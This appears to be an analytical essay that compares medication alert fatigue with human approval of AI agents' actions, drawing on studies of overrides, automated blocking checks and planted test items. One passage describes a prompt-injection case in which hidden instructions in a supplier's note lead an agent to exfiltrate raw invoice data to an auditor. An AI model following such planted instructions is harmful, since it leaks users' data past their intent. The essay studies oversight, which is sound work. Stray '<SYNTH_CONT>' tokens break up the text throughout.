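These numbers reflect the quality of the alerts more than the judgment of the people who override them. Suppose one alert in eleven deserves action, and a doctor overrides every alert without reading any. Ten of every eleven overrides (91 percent) will be appropriate, but the doctor will have missed every alert that deserved action. We therefore can't tell from a high share of appropriate overrides alone whether doctors are using good judgment or overriding by reflex.

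If doctors weighed each alert, they should override less often where overriding is usually a mistake. In Nanji's outpatient study, they overrode 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of kidney alerts, although reviewers found nearly all of the allergy overrides right and nearly all of the kidney overrides wrong. Doctors overrode only 29 percent of duplicate-drug alerts, although those overrides were usually fine. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that a high override rate simply reflects good judgment.

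Other results suggest that doctors do distinguish between alerts, at least when they have relevant information. They treated renewals very differently from new prescriptions, with good reason. They also know more about some dangers than others. A patient can tell the doctor that a recorded penicillin allergy was only an upset stomach, but a decline in kidney function may show up only in a lab result the doctor hasn't looked at lately. This may be why allergy overrides were judged appropriate so much more often, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

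Weingart's view seems right about most alerts but too generous about some overrides. A hospital could silence many allergy and duplicate-drug alerts at little risk. If it also silenced kidney alerts because doctors override them just as often, it would remove warnings that doctors should have heeded.

### Ranking alerts and retiring them

If the alerts are at fault, clinicians should accept better alerts more often. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One centre varied the display of alerts by severity, with hard stops for the most severe, and the other displayed them all the same way. Across 71,350 alerts, clinicians accepted 29 percent at the first centre and 10 percent at the second.

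Clinicians at the tiered centre accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts, compared with 34 percent at the other centre, but this is the least informative result because the tiered centre's clinicians couldn't dismiss those alerts. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, and the tiered centre did better on those too, with 29 percent accepted compared with 10 percent. Because the study compared two hospitals, rather than one hospital before and after a change, some of the gap may come from differences in staff or patients.

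At the centre without tiers, clinicians accepted 34 percent of the most severe alerts and 10 percent of the moderate ones, even though the display didn't distinguish between them. This also counts in their favour, because they must have been reading at least some of the text.

*Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules* describes a children's hospital where a committee switched off clinically irrelevant interaction rules in three rounds between 2011 and 2014. Alerts per 100 orders fell from about 59 to 25 for pharmacists and from about 20 to 15 for prescribers.

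The researchers then looked at interaction alerts that the committee had left alone. Pharmacists had overridden 93 percent of these before the first round and overrode 86 percent afterwards, so the share they heeded doubled, from about 7 percent to 14. The alerts themselves hadn't changed, so the most likely explanation is that pharmacists had more attention to spare for them. But the study had no comparison hospital, and other changes over those three years may have contributed. It also doesn't show whether the additional orders that pharmacists cancelled were the dangerous ones. The hospital's rate of serious medication-safety events fell over the period, and staff reported none connected with the retired rules.

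Even after this effort, pharmacists overrode six of every seven of those alerts. Retiring bad rules helped, but the hospital's override rate would still alarm anyone who judged by that number alone.

### One block in six

The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. This base rate of one in a thousand is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the agent, the task and what counts as harm.

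A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of these actions. Users who approve 97 percent would refuse 3,000 when they should refuse only 100, and they might still approve every harmful one.

An automated check with the error rates that Anthropic published in March would block 83 of the 100 harmful actions in the same set and miss the other 17. It would also wrongly block 0.4 percent of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. Of the 483 blocks, 83 would be correct, or roughly one in six. That positive predictive value is about twice the one in eleven for interaction alerts in older patients, but a person reviewing the blocks would still find that most are mistakes.

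The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate, as the following table shows.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | about two in three |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | about one in six |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | about one in fifty |

If agents become safer, a smaller share of the check's blocks will therefore be correct, even if the check doesn't change. Catching more of the harmful actions wouldn't help much. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a check that caught all 100 harmful actions would still be right in only one of every five blocks. Reducing false positives helps far more, which is why hospitals that want doctors to take alerts seriously start by removing the bad ones.

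Claude Code's users rarely have to review blocks, but their companies may want to know whether the check is working. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". If only one block in six is correct, most of those sessions would have had nothing wrong with them, so a count of blocks is no better a measure of safety than a count of approvals.

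### Asking about plans

Wang and colleagues make an argument about approval requests that resembles Weingart's about alerts. They think that people are indispensable because only users know what they want, but that current requests turn users into "OK-button machines". They propose that software filter out the routine cases and ask for human judgment in proportion to the risk. On this view, an agent should ask less often and explain what is at stake when it does.

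Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of single actions, which appears to support the first half of that advice. Anthropic thinks people scrutinize plans more closely, and that may be right. A plan arrives before the work begins and describes something the user cares about, while a request to run a command arrives during the work.

But a person can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. The plan might use the wrong software library, or do more work than the user wanted. If 39 percent of plans were dangerous, few people would use the product, so most of these rejections are probably about preference. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it.

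A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose users refuse each step 3 percent of the time, as they do with single actions, and reject a plan if they would refuse at least one of its steps. If those refusals are independent, users will reject 39 percent of 16-step plans. Anthropic doesn't report how long the plans are, but the gap could arise even if users review each step no more carefully than they review a single action.

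A plan would not always reveal the danger either. In the .tmp example, the plan might include the step "remove temporary files", which most developers would accept. The agent may not know about the colleague's results when it writes the plan.

### Letting users write the rules

Another way to ask less often is to let people decide in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

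One group approved or refused every action. An AI model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The software then applied those rules.

The people who wrote rules got the weakest protection. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points) and about 15 points less than the AI reviewer. They saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average compared with 18, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent writing the rules.

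Most of them had put off the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they had to decide on those actions one at a time. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and rules automatically allowed the other 15.

This result doesn't fit the idea that better-chosen requests will get better answers. Five of the day's actions, none of them overreach, fell outside the four categories and ran without a request. That left 13 actions that could trigger a request, 7 of them overreach, compared with 7 of 18 for the group that approved everything. The requests had become more informative, yet participants approved more of the overreach. Perhaps writing an "ask" rule for deletions made participants feel they had already considered them, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

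The participants may also have made fewer mistakes than the numbers suggest. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, but a user might welcome some of those actions. The study was also a simulation, so nobody lost money or files through a wrong approval.

### Showing the consequences

The second half of the advice, which is to show what is at stake, has better support. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from cases in which the next step looks innocent. In one, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can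 see the problem.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned each person one of four displays. The first was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a list, in order, of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them into a statement of the consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not state whether this broke the rules. Each person judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

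| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full history added | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Most of the improvement came from the additional facts, and it's less certain that stating the consequence helped. After statistical adjustment, the display that stated the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full history, but the interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

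Decisions also took twice as long with the consequence display as with the short description, and volunteers refused more harmless requests. A developer who gets 100 requests a day would spend almost an hour on them. The two halves of the advice therefore depend on each other, because people can give requests that much attention only if they get far fewer of them.

In the invented example, suppose a person reviews the check's 483 blocks and performs as well as Hossain's volunteers did. With the short description, they would uphold about 37 of the 83 correct blocks and release the other 46 harmful actions. With the consequence display, they would uphold 63 and release 20. They would also free about 340 of the 400 harmless actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the 20 would do. Hospitals make the same trade when they let doctors override alerts.

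There is also an argument for leaving the person out of such decisions. The display relies on software that traces where each file came from, and Hossain and colleagues also tested that software as an automated check. It detected 89 percent of the violations in a separate set of cases, while the volunteers with the best display refused 76 percent of the unsafe requests. The figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different tests. But software that can gather the evidence for a person can sometimes make the decision itself, and the person is then most useful where the user's instruction was vague.

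### Rare dangers

Filtering also changes how often a reviewer encounters a harmful case, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

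Later experiments mostly confirmed the effect but pointed to different causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers take back their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. That suggests people had often noticed the target just after pressing the key for "nothing there". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder, luggage-like images the effect persisted even when volunteers could correct themselves. A developer who approves a command usually can't take the answer back, because the command runs at once.

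Trained professionals also miss problems more often when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known diagnoses into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers there, but 12 percent when they read the same cases in a test set where half the patients had cancer.

How far this counts against filtering depends on which actions the person still sees. In the invented example, one of every six blocks is correct, so someone who reviews the blocks will often see harmful actions. But the actions that the check allows include only the 17 harmful ones it missed, among some 99,500 harmless ones, or about one in 5,900. For a user who had to approve all of those, harmful actions would be almost six times as rare as before the check existed, and probably harder to recognize, since the check had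 already missed them. Adding a good filter in front of ordinary approval requests could therefore make the remaining human review worse.

The experiments on approvals fit the pattern, though reading a command differs from looking for a tool in a picture. Half the requests that Hossain's volunteers saw were unsafe, and with the most basic display they refused 45 percent of those. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command per session, refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The tasks differ in too many ways for rarity alone to explain the gap. Still, a display that helps when half the requests are unsafe may help much less when a user sees one unsafe request a month.

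## The view that people can review well if the work is designed for them

Under both earlier views, people would review less. Some researchers agree that people review AI badly today, but they blame the way companies have arranged the work. They think reviewers would catch much more if they had fewer requests, more time and regular practice, so companies should improve these conditions before giving up on human review.

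### A job that wears down the reviewer

Doctors raised the problem before most of them had heard of AI agents. Wachter, who investigated the Garcia overdose, returned to it with two colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that hospitals cannot rely on clinicians' watchfulness to keep medical AI safe, and suggested ways to design for its limits (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*).

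In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a case that shows why watchfulness may not be enough. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it must document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool was right. The article concludes that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors without reliably protecting patients.

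A prescriber can disagree with a medication alert in one click, but this doctor faces paperwork and legal risk for disagreeing with the tool. We should therefore expect some doctors to defer to it even when they trust their own judgment more. With an approval request, agreeing is easier, and refusing delays the user's own work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this kind of criticism to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They start from the fact that an agent's user has two jobs, getting something done and supervising the agent. Supervising means keeping track of the agent's plan, the tools it is using and its effects so far, and the agent produces all of this faster than anyone can read it.

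Meanwhile, the user gets less practice at the underlying task. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their own version as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also fear that developers will train agents on tired users' approvals, which would reward actions that are easy to approve.

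The argument combines a short-term loss of attention with a long-term loss of skill. The difference affects what employers should do, because a break may restore someone's attention but will not teach them a programming language they have forgotten. Much of the evidence cited for the loss of skill comes from people who gave a task to AI, such as students writing essays, not people who spent their days approving an agent's actions. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality, also suggests that radiologists who rely on AI may become worse at reading scans alone, but it presents this as a concern, not a measured result.

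Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures, some for developers to build and others for employers to adopt. They tested none of them on agent approvals, so the evidence has to come from other work.

### Thinking before seeing the machine's answer

One measure is to have users record their own view before they see the agent's. An approval screen could have the developer state what the agent should be allowed to do before it displays the command. In the .tmp example, the developer might write that the agent can delete anything the build produced but nothing a colleague made. That would give the developer a standard for judging the command, and perhaps a reason to check who made the files.

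*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment on this idea with 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, which the researchers made wrong on a quarter of the questions. In two of the designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three others, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, made people answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

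The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Over all the questions, the forcing designs made no real difference. The table implies that participants did slightly worse with them when the AI was right, with roughly 67 percent of answers correct compared with 72. If every mistake counted equally, the designs would help only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. Agents take harmful actions much less often than that, but losing a database is also far worse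 than a needless refusal.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple delay. Answering first also suits the meal task better than it suits most agent work. Anyone can look at a plate and guess, but a developer often uses an agent because they don't know which command to run.

It is easier to have an opinion about a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026; a different Ghosh) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarizing product reviews. The researchers inserted an error, such as a missing step, into three of the plans. They asked one group what the plan assumed, another what would happen if an important step changed, a third both, and a fourth neither.

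The people who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who considered "what if" questions accepted it most often. That difference was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the people who got no questions. The evidence that some questions work better than others is therefore stronger than the evidence that asking questions helps at all.

But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate review were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as with no questions. In the same analysis, flawed plans also appear easier to judge than sound ones, although the raw results show the opposite. Both oddities would disappear if the model had predicted mistakes instead of accurate reviews, in which case the assumptions questions helped considerably. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve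 the conflict, and we can't conclude much from the experiment until someone does.

Participants rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either set alone, but the combination did not reliably reduce errors. A company that chose its approval screen by asking users what helped them might therefore choose one that does not reliably reduce errors.

### Reviewing finished batches

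Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes at once. The agent in the .tmp example could work on a copy of the project. The developer might then see that the project builds again and that 40 files are gone, including a very large one last edited by a colleague. The developer would learn more from this than from the text of a delete command, and would review the work once instead of being interrupted repeatedly.

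Reviewing changes in batches only works while the user can still undo them. An agent cannot send an email or a payment provisionally, so each of those actions would still need its own approval request.

Mitchell and colleagues don't report comparing batches with single requests. The closest evidence is Hossain's experiment, in which volunteers did better when they saw the agent's full history. But those volunteers judged one action at a time, and a careless reader has more to skim in a batch of 40 changes.

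Medicine offers a discouraging example of people reviewing finished work. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes the researcher Raj Ratwani as saying that when an AI-drafted message contains an error, 75 percent of physicians miss it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves write that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs alone. They propose adding automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment and a second human reviewer for consequential changes.

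### Planted errors in airport baggage

Planted errors have been used in practice longer than any of the other measures. Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, and many countries require it. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag.

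Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe three purposes for planting images of threats in baggage X-rays. The images make threats less rare, which matters because people miss more of what they seldom see. They give officers frequent feedback, which officers would otherwise almost never get. They also let the airport measure each officer's detection rate. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

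At the European airport in the study, officers caught 88 percent of the planted threats. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6 percent of the planted errors. The officers are trained, screening is their whole job and they know that planted threats are coming, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the planting itself contributes. The airport study didn't test that either, but it suggests that people can keep finding rare dangers when an employer organizes the work around finding them.

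The 88 percent may also be too high. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 planted images, and the officers judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those inserted into bags. If officers learn to recognize the planted images, their score will overstate how well they find real weapons.

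Approval software could occasionally plant a harmful command, as in Anthropic's tester experiment, and tell users at once if they approved it. Suppose a developer answers 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Without planted commands, the developer would see a harmful request about once every ten working days. Planting two a day would make harmful requests about 20 times as common, though about 20 of every 21 would be fake.

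Realistic fakes would be hard to make. The .tmp command is dangerous only because of what one file contains, and changing the displayed text cannot reproduce that. Planted commands would therefore tend to be visibly dangerous, and a good score on them would be weak evidence that reviewers catch subtle cases.

Planted errors also add work, since a user who refuses a fake request must then answer the real one behind it. Measuring one person's detection rate with them also takes a while. After a month, or about 40 planted errors, a developer who had caught half of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent. A company could measure a whole team's rate much sooner.

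Mitchell and colleagues would give reviewers who miss planted test items a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data in performance reviews. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Airports already use scores on such tests to decide who may keep screening, so officers have a strong reason to learn what a fake looks like.

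### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

Software could enforce a break after a set number of requests, or pass the remaining requests to a colleague when a reviewer starts answering suspiciously fast. The argument for this dates back to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer signals as a 30-minute session went on. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, such declines are steeper when events come quickly, the task strains memory and the signals are faint. A long session of approval requests can have all three features.

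But performance may decline less when people set their own pace. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that readers of screening mammograms mostly improved as they went on, and cites a study of 22 baggage screeners that found only limited evidence of a decline. The researchers suggest it helps that the image stays in view until the reader is finished, whereas a blip on a radar screen disappears. An approval request also stays in place until someone answers it. But Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session, so it isn't clear which group a developer resembles. None of these studies tested whether a break would help.

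Rotation could also mean doing the same task without AI for a while, to preserve skill. Ophthalmology Times describes a similar proposal for medicine, modelled on aviation, in which hospitals would measure how clinicians perform without AI and require a minimum amount of practice without it. The proposal is based on pilots' experience with automated navigation, not on a trial with clinicians. For a developer, such practice might mean fixing one broken build a week by hand.

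People trained to question AI can still be misled by its mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

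### A reviewer with nothing to gain

The developer who approves a command usually wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the reviewer be someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and that employers drop productivity targets that penalize careful reading. For example, a request to change a live database would go to a colleague whose deadline doesn't depend on it.

They report no experiment on this, but hospital pharmacists have long checked doctors' orders this way. The pharmacist in the Garcia case was independent, with no stake in the dose, but he was too overloaded to give it enough time or attention, and he approved it.

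Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary that names four conditions for useful review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Separating the roles mostly helps with authority. It may reduce knowledge, because the colleague doesn't know what the developer meant by "tidy up". Separation probably works better for reviewing actions that are dangerous whatever the user wanted, such as sending passwords outside the company, than for judging what the user intended.

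### What careful review costs

Almost every measure so far makes review slower. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on software that drafts doctors' notes, argues that hospitals evaluating these tools should count the time and effort of checking the drafts. Companies evaluating AI agents should likewise count the time and effort of reviewing the agents' work.

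Suppose every approval request comes with the 30-second wait from the meal experiment, and the wait raises the detection rate by 19 percentage points, about as much as it raised the rate of right answers in that experiment when the AI was wrong. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, users will stop one more harmful action for every 5,300 or so requests, after about 44 hours of waiting. The wait would save more time than it takes only if the average harmful action destroyed more than a week's work, which is about what the colleague's .tmp file contained. If one request in 100 were harmful, stopping one more harmful action would take less than four and a half hours of waiting.

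Friction therefore makes most sense on a small number of risky requests. Mitchell and colleagues agree that expert attention is scarce, and would let agents do routine work within set limits. But a rule or a model must then pick out the risky requests, and any harmful action it misses will never reach the reviewer, so this view depends on good automated checks almost as much as Anthropic's does.

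Friction can also do harm directly, as it did in the Philadelphia trial, where a near-hard stop delayed treatment for four patients. Users may not tolerate it either. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may prefer systems that encourage them to rely on AI too much. The meal experiment gives only weak support for that, because participants found the forcing designs more complex but did not clearly like them less. Stronger evidence comes from developers. Many Claude Code users already turn approval requests off, and slower requests would give them another reason to do so. An employer could forbid that, but this wouldn't help with people who work alone.

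Some medical writers doubt that human reviewers are worth keeping. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people who use those same systems on complex medical reasoning, but that such tests cover only part of clinical practice. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a compromise in which hospitals would, for now, give clinicians limited, clearly defined reviewing duties and the support to carry them out. In the longer term, regulators would evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that has to be safe without constant supervision by a clinician.

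### Whether people will adapt, or better tools suffice

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will get used to agents, as they got used to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that users already report trouble staying attentive. The last point is weakly supported, since the reports include a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post.

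Medication alerts offer better evidence than search engines do. Prescribers have had decades to adapt to the alerts, and many have done so by clicking through them faster. Claude Code users seem to be adapting similarly, by setting standing rules so that they don't get the requests. People tend to adjust to a stream of interruptions in whatever way takes the least effort, which may not improve their review.

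Others object that better explanations and records of what the agent did would be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own measures are tools. But they argue that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

The experiments support them on explanations but suggest that records can help. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once got only 8 percent of answers right when the AI was wrong, far below those who worked alone. In Hossain's experiment, by contrast, people who saw what the agent had actually done approved fewer unsafe requests. An explanation gives the user reasons to agree with the AI, while a record of its actions provides facts that may count against it. Developers could provide such records without waiting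 for employers to reorganize work.

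## Whether repetition itself wears down attention

Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session than early on. Clinicians who get many alerts also tend to heed a smaller share of them. People usually call both patterns fatigue, but at least three processes could produce them, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Three explanations of a falling response

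If the cause is habituation, repetition alone weakens the response, however accurate the alerts are. A developer who has answered 500 approval boxes that look the same will read the next one less closely, even if one request in ten is dangerous. The response should weaken gradually, recover somewhat after a break, and strengthen when the box looks different.

Cognitive overload means having more information to sort than time or attention allows. It depends on the current load, so it can affect a developer on the first day, for instance when ten requests arrive during a difficult task. It should pass as soon as the load drops.

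The remaining explanation is rational learning. A doctor who has found 19 of the last 20 interaction alerts irrelevant has a reason to spend less time on the next one, and a developer whose agent has never done any damage has a similar reason to approve its next command. If people are learning from experience, they should keep heeding an alert that is usually right, however often they see it. They should also respond more after alerts improve, once they have had time to notice.

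| | What weakens the response | What restores it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Habituation** | Seeing the same thing repeatedly | A break or a new appearance | Vary the display, rotate reviewers, retire old alerts |
| **Cognitive overload** | Too much to sort at one time | A lighter load, almost immediately | Send fewer alerts at once and make them easier to read |
| **Rational learning** | Alerts that are usually wrong, or requests that are nearly always harmless | A higher share that matter, once people notice | Remove the uninformative ones |

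Learning of this kind can still lead to bad decisions. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) mention probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it is correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are correct and a doctor heeds 10 of the 100 without reading any. On average, the doctor will heed only one of the 10 correct alerts. Missing the other nine might be tolerable if they were all trivial, but not if one warned about an order for 38½ tablets.

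The explanations can all be true at once, and many results fit more than one. For example, after the children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction rules, pharmacists heeded twice as large a share of the remaining alerts. Having fewer alerts to sort should reduce overload, and because a larger share were relevant, pharmacists should also learn to read them.

### A test in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from habituation, which they call desensitization. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed these clinicians 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine or a diabetes test. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts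 a year.

If overload was the problem, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should have accepted fewer alerts. The researchers measured the amount of work by counting patients and visits, and its complexity mainly by counting alerts per visit and the patients' other illnesses. They couldn't judge the value of more than a million alerts by hand, so they counted repeats as a measure of uninformative alerts, because earlier research had suggested that repeats seldom tell a clinician anything new. A repeat was the same alert shown to the same clinician about the same patient within a year.

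For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder (95 percent confidence interval, 18 to 40 percent). For each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, they were 10 percent less likely to accept one. The number of patients and visits made no difference.

These are relative changes, so an acceptance rate of 20 percent would fall to 14 percent with one more reminder per visit. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them acts on 0.6 per visit on average. With four reminders and a 14 percent rate, the clinician acts on 0.56. If the relationship is causal, adding the fourth reminder slightly reduces the number the clinician acts on. But the study mainly compared different clinicians, so it can't show what would happen if the same clinician got one more reminder.

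The same numbers could also arise without any loss of attention. Perhaps a typical visit calls for about 0.6 useful actions, however many reminders the software shows. A clinician who reads every reminder carefully would then accept a smaller share as the total grows. Ancker and colleagues didn't assess whether individual overrides were appropriate, so their data can't rule this out.

Two earlier studies that Ancker and colleagues cite make overload more plausible. Miller and colleagues (2011) had experts identify inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and the only factor linked to these was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. In a randomized trial of public health messages, Baseman and colleagues (2013) found that each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41 percent. In the New York clinics, however, clinicians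 who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that those clinicians' patients differed in some way the study did not measure.

### Repeats, and alerts that almost nobody accepts

About a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians overrode 99.9 percent of repeated drug alerts that they had already overridden for the same patient, compared with 58.4 percent of those they had accepted the first time. For reminders, the figures were 87.9 and 51.9 percent.

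The 99.9 percent is less striking given that clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of all drug alerts. Almost any large group of those alerts would have an override rate above 99 percent. It is also often sensible for clinicians to respond consistently, as with the prescription renewals in Weingart's study.

Acceptance of drug alerts was so close to zero that it could hardly fall further. The estimated effect of repeats was similar in size to that for reminders, but it was no longer statistically reliable after adjustment for other factors. The most reliable results therefore concern reminders to do something useful, and we should be careful about applying them to warnings of danger.

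Ignoring reminders may be a cause of repetition as well as a result of it. If a clinician ignores a vaccine reminder, the vaccine is presumably still due at the next visit, and the reminder may appear again. Clinicians who ignore reminders for any reason would then get more repeats.

Ancker and colleagues suggest showing clinicians fewer repeated alerts about the same patient. Coding agents offer a roughly equivalent option to stop asking about a type of command, but it is riskier. A repeated drug alert concerns the same patient and usually the same facts, whereas two commands that delete .tmp files may affect different files. A safer option would stop asking only when the agent repeats an action on the same files under the same instructions.

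### Six new reminders

To test for habituation, the researchers followed six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. If clinicians became habituated, acceptance should have been highest soon after launch and then fallen. Only the reminder for flu vaccines in patients over 65 followed that pattern, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

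This is weak evidence against habituation, because the analysis covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians. The clinicians were also receiving thousands of other reminders, so they may have stopped looking closely at reminders in general before the new ones appeared. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two of them in the field, in which habituation to ordinary notifications spread to security warnings. Making the two look or work differently reduced the effect. If something similar happened in the New York clinics, clinicians would have responded less to a new reminder from its first day, and its acceptance rate would have stayed flat.

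Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the redesigned reviewing jobs, cite Ancker's New York study for the claim that acceptance shifts with fatigue. The study supports the narrower claim that clinicians who get more reminders and more repeats accept a smaller share, and it found no general decline in acceptance over time. The breaks and rotation that Mitchell and colleagues propose make most sense if reviewers get worse the longer they work, so the study gives more support to sending fewer requests.

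### Studies that did find a decline

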